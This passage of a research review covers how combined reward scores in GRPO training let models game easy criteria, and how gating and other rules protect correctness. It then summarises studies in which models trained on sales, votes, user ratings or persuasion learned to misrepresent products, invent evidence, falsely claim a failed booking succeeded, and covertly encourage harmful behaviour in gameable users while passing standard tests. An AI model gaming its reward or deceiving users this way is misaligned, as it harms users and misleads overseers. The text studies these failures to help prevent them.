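Under the theorem, GRPO drives the probability of guessing towards 1, whatever mixture of the three actions the policy starts with. The theorem applies to any symmetric rule that gives more for meeting one criterion than for meeting none and never takes points away for meeting another. Both $\eta$ and $\rho$ must be below 1, and each group must have at least two responses. Li and colleagues also assume that every update equals its average over all the groups the policy might have produced, which removes the effect of chance from training. The result still holds if GRPO doesn't divide by the spread.

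They then simulated training with the values in the table. At the start, the policy took the useless action 50% of the time, worked through the problem 45% of the time and guessed 5% of the time. The true reward gave correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1. It rose at first because worked solutions replaced the useless action, then fell towards 0.19 as guesses replaced worked solutions. A policy that always worked through the problem would have earned 0.83.

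Under GRPO, guesses made up 99% of the policy's choices after about 10,000 updates. With $\rho = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.8$ and a different starting mixture, this took about a million updates. The theorem therefore describes where training ends up, and a real run may stop long before that.

Whether the outcome is bad depends on what the developer wants. If the developer's true weights are $w_P$ for the primary criterion and $w_A$ for the secondary one, the worked solution is better only when $\rho w_P > w_A$. A developer who cares about brevity as much as correctness should prefer the guess, because it is more reliable.

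In Li's model, guessing earns the highest average score, so even a perfect optimiser would choose it, and only a different score would help. In Yuan's mathematics run, by contrast, a response that met all three criteria would have earned the most, but training led the policy away from such responses. More attempts at each problem might have helped there.

### Why a smaller weight may not be enough

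Reducing the secondary criterion's weight would solve the problem in Li's model if training simply followed average scores. Training would then favour the worked solution as long as the weight on brevity was less than $\rho$ times the weight on correctness. For a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, almost any reduction would be enough. For one that it solves 5% of the time, the weight on brevity would have to be less than a twentieth of the weight on correctness.

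GRPO's division by the spread undermines even this. Suppose that none of eight responses is correct and exactly one is short. If brevity has weight $w$, the short response scores $w$ and the other seven score 0. The mean is $w/8$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,w/8$, so the short response's advantage is

$$A = \frac{w - w/8}{\sqrt{7}\,w/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The weight cancels out, so the short wrong answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 1, 0.1 or one in a million.

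The result changes if another of the eight answers is correct but long. When correctness and brevity both have a weight of 1, the correct answer and the short wrong one each get +1.73. When the weight on brevity is cut to 0.1, the correct answer gets +2.63 and the short wrong one gets −0.11. A small weight on brevity therefore keeps training from rewarding short wrong answers on problems that the policy often solves, but it may make no difference on hard problems, where a group often contains no correct answer.

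Li and colleagues calculated the outcome for groups of eight when no response can meet both criteria. When the primary success rate was 0.75 or more, any secondary weight below the primary weight was low enough to stop training from favouring guessing. When the rate was 0.2 or less, training favoured guessing at every weight they tried, down to a thousandth of the primary weight, even if the policy began with 85% worked solutions. Training sets usually mix easy and hard problems, so a weight that is safe for some problems can fail on others.

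Their experiments with language models are partly consistent with this. In one, they used a deliberately meaningless secondary criterion that gave a response credit if its final answer was a negative number, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with weights between 0.1 and 0.5 on this criterion. Every run ended with almost all answers negative and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone. Smaller weights only delayed the collapse. The larger Qwen3-4B, trained with a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the secondary criterion, avoided the collapse and reached 49%, about the same as with correctness alone. A developer can sometimes find a safe weight, but can't assume it will be safe for another model.

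Giving secondary criteria less weight raises the same difficulty. When Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy twice the weight of format or length, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 37.5% under equal weights, but still ten points below the untrained model. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems in no more than 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. A developer who made a modest change and saw almost no difference could easily conclude that the weight didn't matter.

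### Brevity, speed and a search agent

In one experiment with criteria closer to ones that developers might use, Li and colleagues gave a point for a correct answer and a point for using fewer than 200 tokens. Qwen3-4B ended with 21% accuracy and an average response of nine tokens, compared with 50% accuracy when trained on correctness alone. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B failed in the same way. Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, it skipped the working and answered 1 instead of 4.

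Programming gave a similar result when Li and colleagues rewarded programs for passing all their tests and for running in under 60 milliseconds. Before this training, Qwen3-4B solved 46% of problems at least once in four attempts. Training on correctness alone raised this to 59%, but training on the sum of correctness and speed lowered it to 35%. A program can run very fast by doing no work. In one example from the smaller model, the program printed a constant without reading its input.

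Using a larger model helped somewhat. Li and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiments on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the largest they tested. With the brevity criterion (fewer than 512 tokens in this test), the model's answers shrank to a few tokens early in training and then grew again. Its final accuracy was 58%, compared with 71% when trained for correctness alone. With the negative-number criterion, its accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only model for most of the run, then collapsed to 4%. The leading commercial models may behave differently.

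*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a system with five criteria, compared with two or three in the experiments so far. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model earned credit for an answer that overlapped with the correct one and for using words from the passages it had found. It lost points for making many searches, repeating queries or sending badly formed commands to the search tool. The score was a weighted sum of these five terms, and four of them could improve it when the answer was wrong.

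Verma's table suggests that the score and accuracy split earlier than around step 1302, where Verma places the split. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1000, while the training score climbed to about 0.50. Around step 1302, the score was still rising as accuracy fell, and responses had become so long that they ran into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1416. Verma concluded that the cause was the way the score combined its criteria.

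This is one project, and its early evaluations often used only about 36 questions from each data set, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. Another of Verma's results complicates the diagnosis, because a run that rewarded only overlap with the correct answer also collapsed, at around step 600, after the model began making many pointless searches. Verma's explanation is that several different criteria rarely stop providing useful differences at the same time, so the model can still learn from the others when one does. If that is right, the secondary criteria both kept the system learning and gave it a way to score well with wrong answers.

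### When the easy criterion does not take over

Equal weights don't always reduce accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues used the same three criteria and weights to train DeepSeek-Math-7B, its average accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%. The model had little accuracy to lose. Before training, it also used the required format in only 20% of its answers, and learning to finish an answer properly may have helped it get more right.

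Gains on an easier criterion seem less likely to come at the expense of a harder one when the two tend to rise together. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, all scored by one reward model. With fixed equal weights, all three scores rose for both models. The same reward model provided the test scores, so they may overstate how much the responses improved.

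Yuan and colleagues also tried Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that compares a response's score with a separate model's prediction, rather than with a group average as GRPO does. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell only from 55.9% to 54.3%, far less than under GRPO. These are again single runs, but they suggest that comparing responses within small groups contributed to the larger loss.

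An early fall in accuracy can also be temporary. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on correctness and length, its length score came close to the maximum within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, but began to fall again after about 400 steps. At the end of training, accuracy was slightly higher than the original model's on one set of competition problems (64.5% against 62.0%) and lower on AIME (23.1% against 29.8%).

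Whether training favours the easiest criterion depends largely on whether a response can earn the easy points without giving up the hard ones. Li's mathematical model leaves out an action that is always brief and also makes a serious attempt at the problem, because a serious attempt rarely fits in a few words. Format usually doesn't force this trade-off, since a model can put tags around a full solution with almost no effect on the solution itself. DeepSeek gave format and accuracy equal weight when it trained R1-Zero, and the model's reasoning still improved.

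## Which ways of combining criteria protect the main one?

In the failures described so far, a model could earn points for an easy criterion while getting the answer wrong. A developer could make those points smaller, withhold them from wrong answers, or change their value during training. Li and colleagues compared several such rules by training the same models on the same mathematics problems for 500 steps each. The secondary criterion was either brevity (fewer than 200 tokens) or a negative final answer, as in their earlier experiments.

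The table shows pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts at a new problem is correct. In the formulas, $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is 1 if the response meets the secondary criterion and 0 if not.

| Rule | Score | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
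| Correctness alone | $c$ | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | $(c+s)/2$ | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Smaller weight | $0.9c+0.1s$ | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | $\min(c,s)$ | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | $c+\nu s$, with $\nu$ changing | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Separate normalisation (MO-GRPO) | $c$ and $s$ standardised, then added | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
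| Gating | $c(1+s)/2$ | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

Only gating stayed close to correctness alone in all four columns. Li and colleagues estimate the noise in their test results at about 0.02, far smaller than most of these gaps.

The brevity results for the 4B model also show how easily a developer could miss the problem. Models trained under the failed rules all scored almost three times as high as the untrained model, which did badly because its responses kept hitting the 512-token limit. A developer could see how much the brevity points lowered the score only by comparing these models with one trained on correctness alone.

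Giving the secondary criterion a smaller weight protected the main one in one case out of four. In the 4B brevity run, training didn't maximise the combined score. The final model's answers were always short but correct only 20% of the time, so it averaged about 0.28 on the formula, which weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1. The model trained on correctness alone would have averaged 0.47 on the same formula.

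### Requiring everything at once

The minimum gives no credit to a short wrong answer, but it gives none to a long correct answer either. Before training, only 0.3% of the 4B model's responses were both correct and short, so the minimum had very little to reinforce. A bare guess of about nine tokens was right one time in five, so guessing scored higher on average than working through a problem at length.

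With the negative-answer criterion, the models could earn reward only on the roughly 5% of problems with a negative solution. The 1.7B model learned slowly from these problems and finished below the correctness-only model. The 4B model learned to give negative answers to 76% of all problems.

This doesn't rule out scoring by the weaker quality in general. These criteria were yes-or-no, so a correct solution of 201 tokens scored the same as a wrong one. A graded measure of length would have given the model some credit for getting closer to the length limit.

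### Constraints

A constraint keeps one quantity above a threshold while training maximises another. One way to enforce it is with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the system is breaking the constraint and falls once the system meets it. Li and colleagues adapted a method that Moskovitz and colleagues published in 2024, and required at least half of the responses to meet the secondary criterion:

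$$r = c + \nu s, \qquad \nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \nu + 0.05\,(0.5 - \bar{s})\big)$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the share of responses in the latest batch that met the secondary criterion, and the multiplier $\nu$ starts at 0.5. If every response is short, each update lowers $\nu$ by 0.025. After twenty updates $\nu$ reaches zero, and from then on the model trains on correctness alone.

That came too late because the 4B model had already switched to bare guesses. Shortcut lock-in kept it writing nine-token answers until the end of training.

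But Li and colleagues tested only one constraint, a minimum for brevity, which is an odd choice if the aim is to protect correctness. They didn't test a minimum for correctness, or Safe RLHF, another constraint-based method that they cite, so we can infer little from their result about constrained training in general.

### Gating

Gating gives credit for the secondary criterion only when the response meets the main one. The general formula is

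$$r = c\,\frac{1+\lambda s}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer scores 0.5 and a short correct answer scores 1. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives correctness alone. As $\lambda$ grows, the score of a long correct answer shrinks towards zero and the rule approaches the minimum. What makes gating work better than the minimum is therefore the partial credit for answers that are merely correct.

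The exact value of $\lambda$ mattered little. When Li and colleagues varied it from 0.25 to 4 on the 1.7B model with the brevity criterion, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for correctness alone and 12% for the plain sum.

They also proved a counterpart to their theorem about guessing. In the same model of a single problem, a guess now scores $\eta$ on average and a worked solution scores $\eta + (1-\eta)\rho/(1+\lambda)$. With the earlier values ($\rho = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.1$) and $\lambda = 1$, these averages are 0.10 and about 0.51. Under the new theorem, GRPO drives the probability of the worked solution towards 1 from any starting mixture and for any positive $\lambda$, provided that $\rho$ is above zero and $\eta$ is below 1. A short wrong answer always has the lowest score in its group, so its advantage is never positive, however GRPO rescales the scores. The proof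 relies on the same simplifications as before and on the developer having gated on the right criterion.

Correctness alone did slightly better on pass@4, but adding the secondary criterion improved the responses in other ways. On the 4B model, gating cut the average response by 44%, from 310 tokens to 175, and raised the share of responses that were both correct and short from 12% to 33%, though pass@4 was about five points lower. In the programming experiment, the gated 4B model solved about as many problems as the correctness-only model (0.595 against 0.593), and its programs ran in 434 milliseconds on average instead of 486.

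Accuracy fell further for Meta's Llama models, for which Li and colleagues set the limit at 128 tokens. Gating left the 3B model at 66% and the 8B model at 63%, compared with 77% for both when trained on correctness alone. The minimum and the Lagrangian didn't collapse here either, and the Lagrangian kept both models above 60%. Gating stops wrong answers from earning reward for being short, but a tight length limit still lowers accuracy.

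Where correctness is a matter of degree, the gate can open gradually. Verma did this for the Wikipedia search agent, whose answers earn a score $F$ between 0 and 1 for their overlap with the correct one:

$$r = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,b$$

Here $b$ is the weighted total of the other four terms and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier on $b$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when $F$ is 0.5 and 0.73 when $F$ is 1. Because $b$ includes the penalties, an agent that gives a completely wrong answer loses no reward for wasted searches.

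Verma reports that the agent did worse without the gate. The size of the benefit is hard to judge, because two evaluations of the best gated model, each with 500 questions per data set, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't found out why they differ. Verma also warns that gating fails when nearly every answer scores zero, because the gate then never opens. For such tasks, Verma suggests first training the model on examples or giving partial credit.

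### Does separate normalisation help?

Ordinary GRPO adds the criteria up and then standardises the total. MO-GRPO and GDPO standardise each criterion within the group first and then add the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{s_{ik} - \text{mean}(s_k)}{\text{std}(s_k)}$$

Here $s_{ik}$ is response $i$'s score on criterion $k$. GDPO then rescales these sums across the whole batch. With two responses, meeting both criteria now gives an advantage of +1.41, twice the +0.71 for meeting one, so the two cases no longer receive the same advantage in training.

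Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, found that it beat GRPO in most of their tests. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, its average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The model also followed the required format more often with GDPO (80.7% against 76.3%). Yuan and colleagues tested GDPO independently on their three mathematics criteria and found a much larger difference, with an accuracy of 52.5% for GDPO and 37.5% for GRPO. But MO-GRPO, which uses nearly the same formula as GDPO, collapsed in all four of Li's mathematics tests.

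A worked example suggests how both results can occur. Suppose that four of eight responses are correct but long, one is short but wrong, and three are neither correct nor short. Under the plain sum, the four correct responses and the short wrong one all get an advantage of +0.77. Normalising each criterion separately gives each correct response +0.62 and the short wrong one +1.65, because it magnifies whichever success is rarer. This helps when correct answers are rare and short ones are common, but it does harm when short answers are the rarer ones.

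Short answers were very rare in Li's experiments. Before training, about 1% of the 4B model's responses were under 200 tokens. Liu's limit of 4,000 tokens left room for a serious attempt, and the models were already strong. Before this training, DeepSeek-R1-7B, a smaller model in DeepSeek's R1 family, solved 94% of the MATH problems, and 74% of its responses were within the limit.

These conditions also matter in Li's mathematical model. If worked solutions succeed 90% of the time outside the cases that meet both criteria, a policy that already works through problems keeps doing so under MO-GRPO only when the compatibility $\eta$ is above 0.18. If they succeed 75% of the time or less, even a compatibility of 0.6 isn't enough. However, neither group varied these conditions one at a time in language models, and the experiments also differed in data, group size and other training settings.

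The two groups also made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues mainly tested whether GDPO beat GRPO, while Li and colleagues measured how much correctness a model lost compared with training on correctness alone. GDPO can beat GRPO and still produce a less accurate model than training on correctness alone. On AIME, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 63.7% before Liu's training, 54.6% after GRPO and 56.9% after GDPO. In Yuan's test, GDPO left accuracy below the untrained model's 55.9%. In both cases, separate normalisation reduced the loss but didn't prevent it.

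Verma had less success with a similar method, also called GDPO. None of its four versions beat the gated score, and Verma blames criteria that rise and fall together, such as finding good evidence and making more searches. At least one run ran out of memory and ended early, so these results are weak evidence against the idea.

Liu and colleagues also tried a "conditioned reward", in which a response earns its length point only if it is correct. Adding that point to the one for correctness gives a score of 0, 1 or 2, so the reward is Li's gating formula with $\lambda = 1$ on a different scale. Their results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME are therefore a separate test of gating.

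| | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length point | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length point | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length point | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length point | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Under GRPO, conditioning helped on AIME but lowered accuracy by about a point on three of the other four problem sets. Under GDPO, it raised accuracy on three of the five sets, including AIME, and left the other two almost unchanged. GDPO with conditioning was the only method in the table to beat the untrained model, but it produced more long answers than ordinary GDPO.

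Conditioning also made the weights more useful to a developer choosing a balance between criteria. Lowering the ordinary length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had barely changed the model's behaviour, but lowering the weight on the conditioned point from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

### Adaptive weights and the trouble with averages

Yuan and colleagues let the weights change during training. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), calculates a priority for each criterion and gives it a matching share of the total weight:

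$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

The factor $S_i$ is large when criterion $i$ scores below the average of all the criteria, $V_i$ is large when its scores vary a lot, and $P_i$ is large when it has stopped improving. $S_i$ is defined as $\ln(1 + e^{5(\bar{\mu} - \mu_i)})$, where $\mu_i$ is the criterion's recent average and $\bar{\mu}$ is the mean of these averages across all criteria.

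Suppose accuracy averages 0.3, format and length each average 0.9, and the three criteria are equal on the other two factors. The weights become 2.32 for accuracy and 0.34 each for format and length. A correct answer that fails on both format and length now scores 2.32, and a wrong answer that meets both scores 0.68. With equal weights, the correct answer would have scored 1 and the wrong answer 2.

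Yuan and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to compare AMRP with fixed weights and two simpler adaptive rules. The figures are averages over three sets of mathematics problems, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Higher for low-scoring criteria | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
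| Higher for fast-improving criteria | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP was the only method that left the model more accurate than before training, but it had the lowest average score of the four trained models. Yuan and colleagues attribute AMRP's lower format and length scores to long solutions that hit the token limit. A developer who chose the method with the highest average would pick the rule that favours fast-improving criteria and get a model less accurate than the untrained one.

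Li's experiments have the same problem. On the plain average of correctness and brevity, the 4B model that had learned to guess scores 0.60, higher than the gated model's 0.57. When a combined score causes a failure, the failing model will often score well on it, so a developer has to check the main criterion separately.

If someone valued accuracy, format and length equally, though, the average would be the right test and AMRP would be a step backwards. Yuan and colleagues can call it an improvement because they care most about accuracy. AMRP raises the weight on whichever criterion is lagging, which in these experiments was usually the one that mattered most. If format had lagged behind accuracy, AMRP would have raised the weight on format.

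### Choosing the main criterion

Gating requires someone to choose which criterion comes first. Li and colleagues tried to automate this choice with Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). Before the main training begins, TAG trains a separate copy of the model on each criterion alone for 300 steps. It then gates on the criterion whose copy moved least from the original model.

The measure takes text written by the trained copy and asks how much likelier the copy was to write it than the original model:

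$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{average of } \log \pi'(y) - \log \pi_0(y)}{\text{average length of } y}$$

Here $y$ is a response from the trained copy $\pi'$, and $\pi_0$ is the original model. The formula is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence per token. The idea is that gaming a criterion usually requires behaviour that the original model almost never showed, such as answering every problem with the same negative number. On the 4B model, the copy trained on brevity drifted by 4.18, and the copy trained on correctness drifted by 1.01. TAG selected correctness in every test on the two smaller Qwen models, where the other criterion's drift was between 2.8 and 23 times as large.

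It is essential to measure the change on the trained copy's text. When Li and colleagues measured it on the original model's text instead, brevity had the smaller drift on the 4B model (0.15 against 0.68), because the original model rarely writes the bare guesses that reveal the problem.

A small drift doesn't show that a criterion is important, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The method favours whatever the model can satisfy by behaving much as it already does. Training a model to answer in English when it nearly always does so would hardly change it, and TAG might then gate every other criterion on it. A developer who knows what the system is for can probably judge better which criterion matters most.

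Even that developer may be unable to name a single main criterion. This matters little when the criteria improve together, as helpfulness, correctness and coherence did in Yuan's experiments with open-ended questions. AMRP raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average there only from 78.9 to 79.5. It matters much more for a medical chatbot that has to be both accurate and safe. If the developer gates on accuracy and treats safety as a bonus, an accurate but dangerous answer scores 0.5, while a cautious answer with one factual error scores 0. Gating on both would give nothing to an accurate answer that leaves out one warning. The minimum failed because of the same lack of partial credit. Li and colleagues leave the case of several main criteria to future work.

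## What do models learn when sales, votes or engagement are the score?

The experiments described so far all included correctness among the criteria, even when training sacrificed it. Scores based on sales, votes or engagement often don't measure truth at all. A sales score counts purchases, so a false claim that nobody checks can help sell a product as well as a true one. Several groups have trained models on such scores in simulated markets, elections and courtrooms. Most found more deception afterwards, but the increase varied greatly in size.

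### Sales pitches, campaign statements and posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

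The model wrote two versions for each training item. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated 20 audience members with different personas. In each role, it commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the version that most of the audience chose. Text feedback does this too, and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments.

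The sales prompt told the model to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description", and the other two prompts told it to stay faithful to the biography or the facts. But faithfulness was an omitted criterion, with a weight of zero in the score. The audience saw the two pitches but not the product description, so it couldn't mark a pitch down for contradicting the description.

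El and Zou had GPT-4o check the test messages for harm. In the table, the gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, in percentage points above 50%. Each harm is shown as the percentage of messages containing it before and after training, with the relative change in brackets.

| Task | Model and method | Gain | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection | +0.08 | Misrepresentation 0.91 → 1.43 (+57.1%) |
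| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | Misrepresentation 0.91 → 1.27 (+39.6%) |
| Sales | Llama, rejection | +6.26 | Misrepresentation 2.28 → 2.41 (+5.7%) |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | Misrepresentation 2.28 → 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection | +2.41 | Populism 26.69 → 30.01 (+12.5%); disinformation 5.70 → 6.97 (+22.3%) |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | +3.04 | Populism 26.69 → 29.87 (+11.9%); disinformation 5.70 → 7.23 (+26.8%) |
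| Elections | Llama, rejection | +4.16 | Populism 23.02 → 24.45 (+6.2%); disinformation 5.08 → 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | +4.87 | Populism 23.02 → 24.97 (+8.5%); disinformation 5.08 → 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection | +5.44 | Unsafe encouragement 1.60 → 1.69 (+5.6%); disinformation 1.66 → 3.97 (+139.2%) |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | +7.51 | Unsafe encouragement 1.60 → 1.86 (+16.3%); disinformation 1.66 → 4.79 (+188.6%) |
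| Social media | Llama, rejection | +2.82 | Unsafe encouragement 0.98 → 1.24 (+26.5%); disinformation 7.78 → 6.64 (−14.7%) |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | +2.43 | Unsafe encouragement 0.98 → 1.37 (+39.8%); disinformation 7.78 → 5.53 (−28.9%) |

Some of the relative increases are large because the starting rates were low. The 57% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches in 1,024. The check was also noisy at this scale, and the trained model's rate varied between 1.27% and 1.66% when El and Zou ran it three times. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation under text feedback was larger, at about 32 extra posts in 1,024.

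The paper's abstract mixes results from different runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the 14.0% comes from text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in populism and disinformation.

### Did deception produce the gains?

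El and Zou's figures only partly support their description of competitive success as "achieved at the cost of alignment". Qwen gained just 0.08 points in sales from rejection fine-tuning, yet its misrepresentation rose more than in any other sales run. On social media, Llama got more likes while its disinformation fell.

Even where sales and deception rose together, deception can't explain most of the gain. Llama's sales rose by 5.93 points with text feedback, while its measured misrepresentation rose by 0.32 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, those pitches would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. The rest presumably came from other changes, such as livelier writing. El and Zou didn't train a model on randomly chosen pitches, which would have shown whether fine-tuning alone makes a model invent more details.

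The checks were narrow. A message counted as disinformation only if it contained a number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source, so a false statement without a number would have passed. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. People reviewed 20 messages for each check and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, although it missed four of the ten posts they considered unsafe encouragement.

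The results also depended on the audience. The first audience was a set of personas that included film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with short demographic profiles giving age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The gains were similar or larger, but harm rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, down from 18 of 20 with the first audience. Misrepresentation and populism still rose every time. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

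In one test with real people, 38 participants compared pairs of Llama's pitches for 49 products, one written before training with text feedback and one after, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. El and Zou treated the choices as independent although each participant made about 24 of them, so their significance test probably overstates the certainty. The participants confirmed that the pitches had become more persuasive, but they didn't judge whether the pitches were true.

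### Users who are easy to manipulate

An average gain can hide serious harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

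In another setting, users discussed personal problems, such as the temptation to use drugs. Williams and colleagues made a small share of these users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Each user's background gave clues about which answer would earn a good rating, so the model didn't need to compromise between the two groups. This happened even when the background didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

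Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity didn't detect the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original.

Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. Mixing in examples from safety training, which made up as much as 75% of the data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking.

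All of these users were simulated, but a later, separate experiment used real people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 participants, covering 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also lowered factual accuracy. The link between persuasion and inaccuracy therefore also appears with real audiences, although this doesn't prove that the false claims caused the persuasion.

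Developers have also trained models on feedback from deployed products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on real users' reactions to predict whether a response will receive a "Love" reaction. Training combined this model's score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, whereas Williams and colleagues had used user ratings alone. The paper reports that users were more satisfied, without a loss on its core safety and helpfulness objectives. However, an average reaction rate wouldn't reveal harm confined to 2% of users.

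*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a reward model on the performance of past advertisements. Given two advertisements it hadn't seen, the reward model picked the more successful one about 57% of the time. The developers added a penalty for length because the ad-writing model had started writing longer text. Too much training could still raise the reward model's scores, but it made the advertisements repetitive or irrelevant.

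### When persuasion or profit is the whole score

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of deception in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained Qwen models with GRPO to act as prosecutors in 1,121 cases based on trials at the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Another language model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three rounds of argument. The score was the rise in that probability, plus a small reward for format. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so an auditor could check whether the prosecutor had invented any.

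When a juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, Qwen3-4B raised it by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterwards. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Wei and colleagues also found that the models invented more in two tasks the models had not been trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to follow nutrition advice.

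Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials, adjusting for the strength of each case and the prompt. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure on the juror were among the methods most strongly associated with success, but so was logical argument. The score didn't depend on whether a method was honest, so training could favour whichever methods were easiest for the model to improve.

The models may have invented some claims by mistake rather than to deceive. When Wei and colleagues showed the models a fixed set of invented claims, later versions were more likely to accept them as real evidence. Training for persuasion seems to have made the models worse at recognising what the evidence contained.

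In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen found that training for profit had a similar effect. They trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over everyday goods and rewarded it only for its share of the surplus, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. If a buyer would pay up to $2 for a bag of rice and a seller would accept as little as $1, the surplus is $1. Training the buyer lowered the average price by 45% of the surplus, or 45 cents in this example. Training the seller raised it by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method.

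Honesty fell in both roles, by 0.35 for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for the trained seller, on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful, even against the model's own interest). GPT-5.2 gave these scores, and scores from another company's model also fell.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then removed the written messages, so the two sides saw only each other's offers. The trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared, which suggests it depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller still got higher prices, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. The seller's gains came mainly from aggressive offers, so its loss of honesty may have been more a side effect than a cause of those gains.

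### Agents with a target to meet

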